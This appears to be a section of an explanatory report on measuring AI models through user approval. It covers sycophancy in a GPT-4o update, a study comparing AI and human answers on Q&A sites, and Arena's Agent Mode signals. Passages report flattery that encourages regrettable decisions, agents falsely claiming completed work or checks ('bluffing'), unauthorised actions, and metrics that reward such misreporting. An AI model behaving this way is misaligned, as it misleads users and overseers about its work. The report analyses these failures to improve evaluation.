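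Users' later judgements of a response are less reliable when the harm is hard to see. A user who asks whether to confront a friend, and hears that she is entirely right, may lose the friend and still think the advice was good. If researchers ask only for her opinion, flattery can influence the later rating as well as the first one. They would also need to record what she did, and preferably whether she and the friend still speak.

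OpenAI's tests of its flattering GPT-4o update all measured approval or use over a short period, so they lacked evidence of later effects on users. A person who enjoys being agreed with may click thumbs-up, choose the agreeable answer and come back the next day, even if she later regrets an impulsive decision that the model encouraged.

A direct test would randomly assign users to the old or new version of a model, then ask them a few weeks later about decisions they had discussed with it. The researchers would also have to contact people who stopped using the model, because those it served badly may be the first to leave. For people who talk to a chatbot for company, the follow-up might need to last months and cover sleep, mood and time with other people. Comparing heavy and light users would not work, since loneliness may be the reason for heavy use.

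### Popular answers and preferred answers

Question-and-answer websites record another possible outcome, how many votes readers give an answer. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Raw vote counts depend heavily on how many people see a question, so the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels of engagement.

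Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to write an answer for each level and had 100 people compare AI answers with real ones from the websites. For each pair, the annotators said which answer seemed more human-written and which they would prefer to like or endorse. In the main set of 134 comparisons, they judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% but preferred it in 60.4% (95% interval 52.0% to 68.3%). The annotators usually picked out the human answer, so mistaking AI answers for human ones can't explain the preference. Zhang and colleagues caution that asking both questions together may have influenced the replies.

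The study measured engagement on real websites only for the human answers. The researchers never posted the AI answers there, so nobody knows how many votes they would have received. The study therefore doesn't show that people prefer AI answers in a test but ignore them on real websites.

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to score every answer for logic (claims, evidence and explicit reasoning), affect (emotional appeal) and expression (memorable wording). When the models wrote for higher engagement, they added more explicit logic, whereas more popular human answers tended to have more affect and expression and very slightly less logic. The researchers call the models' pattern "AI preference", but it describes how the models write rather than what human raters choose.

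The models were partly right about what makes an answer popular. The researchers trained a program on the human answers to predict engagement from the scores for logic, affect and expression, then applied it to the AI answers. Its ranking correlated at 0.759 with the models' target levels, so the models were evidently also adding qualities that go with popularity. A program trained on the AI answers did no better than chance on the human ones (−0.073), and it relied more on logic.

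Zhang and colleagues also tested a way of rewriting AI answers to remove excessive explanation. This reduced the measured gap between AI answers and popular human ones by an average of 54.4% across four model families. Annotators preferred the rewritten answers to human ones in 67.4% of 132 comparisons, seven percentage points more than for the original AI answers. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance, so the test does not clearly show that making answers statistically more like popular human ones makes people like them more.

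Votes on these websites are also a poor measure of benefit. Ranking answers to the same question removes differences in audience between questions, but an answer posted early or by a well-known writer still has an advantage. Even the best program in the study picked the most popular of four answers only 43.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Like preference ratings, votes express approval, so a funny story about an overflowing cake might get the most votes without telling the baker which pan to use.

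To find out whether AI answers earn less engagement than people's stated preferences suggest, a website would have to randomly show visitors either an AI or a human answer in the same position and count votes per view. It could then ask visitors whether the answer solved their problem.

### What Agent Mode measures

Arena's Agent Mode, which Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates to June 4, 2026, collects evidence while people work. A visitor gives one agent, a model that can run commands, search the web and write files, a job such as building a website. Arena assigns the model at random and does not reveal which one it is. In one week, visitors started 160,480 tasks, most often writing code. There is no second response to compare, so the ranking uses five signals instead of votes:

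| Signal | What Arena records | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task | The user's opinion |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaint | The user's opinion |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's response to a correction | The user's opinion |
| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needs after its own command fails | Activity log |
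| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that does not exist | Activity log |

For each signal, Arena (2026) estimates what it calls a treatment effect. When every model has the same chance of selection, this is

effect of model A = average result in A's sessions − average of all the models' results

Arena reweights the sessions when the chances differ. Its help page describes the overall score as the plain average of the five effects (Arena, 2026). Arena announced new signals and definitions in November 2026, so these details apply to the earlier version.

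Three-fifths of that score comes from users' opinions of the work and two-fifths from how smoothly the agent used its tools. None of the five signals is a test of the finished product. An agent could call only real tools, recover quickly from every failed command and still build a booking page that loses customers' orders.

The users' opinions are probably better informed than most votes between two chat answers, because users bring their own tasks, can open the files and run the code, and sometimes continue for hundreds of turns. Models are also assigned at random, so a model can't score well just by attracting easier tasks or more forgiving users.

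But users may approve failed work if they don't notice the failure. Suppose model A completes 70 of 100 tasks and admits failing the other 30. Model B completes 60 but claims to have completed all 100, and its users discover half of the 40 false claims. If users approve whenever they believe the work is done, A gets 70 approvals and B gets 80. B's 10-percentage-point advantage on confirmed success adds 2 points to its overall lead, or 4 points if praise follows the same pattern. In Arena's August 13 ranking (2026), about 4 points separated the first model from the eighth.

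Arena found that agents usually cover every part of a request but occasionally present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". In October 2026, it introduced an Alignment Index, which covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions. The index measures how often agents say a task is complete when it isn't, take unauthorised actions, or wrongly attribute something to the user. Arena reports that newer models do better but that even leading ones sometimes claim to have made checks they never performed. The index measures completed work more closely than user approval does, although its accuracy depends on how well Arena can tell whether a task is complete. Because the index is separate from Arena's main ranking, false claims don't directly lower a model's score on the main ranking.

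Some of the five signals, including steerability and bash recovery, can also mislead because Arena can calculate them only after something has gone wrong. Suppose two models each attempt 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. The stronger model makes mistakes only on the hard tasks and fixes half of them after the user's correction, so its steerability is 50%. The weaker model makes mistakes on all 20 hard tasks and on 40 of the easy ones. It fixes 40% of the hard mistakes and 90% of the easy ones, or 44 out of 60, so its steerability is 73%. The weaker model gets a much better score despite making three times as many mistakes and being worse at fixing the hard ones. Assigning models at random doesn't prevent this, because the model affects which sessions include a correction.

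Missing feedback could cause a similar problem. A user who gives up may close the window without clicking "disapprove". If Arena leaves out tasks without a click, a model that drives users away could look better than one whose dissatisfied users stay and click "disapprove". Arena may also switch to another model when a response is likely to fail, which helps the user but could hide the original model's failure.

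Arena publishes one outcome that doesn't depend on opinion, the cost of each task. In the August ranking, Claude Opus 5 led with a score 12.19 points above average and a median cost of $1.78 per task. GPT 5.6 Luna scored 4.28 points above average at $0.04. These costs include the extra steps a model takes and the extra turns a user needs to be satisfied, so a model with low list prices can still be expensive. The overall score doesn't include cost, and the approvals don't show whether the higher-scoring model is worth more than 40 times the price.

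Arena could observe more of what happens to the agent's work. Since August 26, users have been able to connect a project on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and have the agent submit its changes there for review. A user who merges the changes is still expressing an opinion, but she is also risking her own code. With her permission, Arena could check whether the project's tests still passed and how much of the new code remained a month later. That would extend Mozannar and colleagues' 60-second survival test to a period long enough for many hidden errors to surface.
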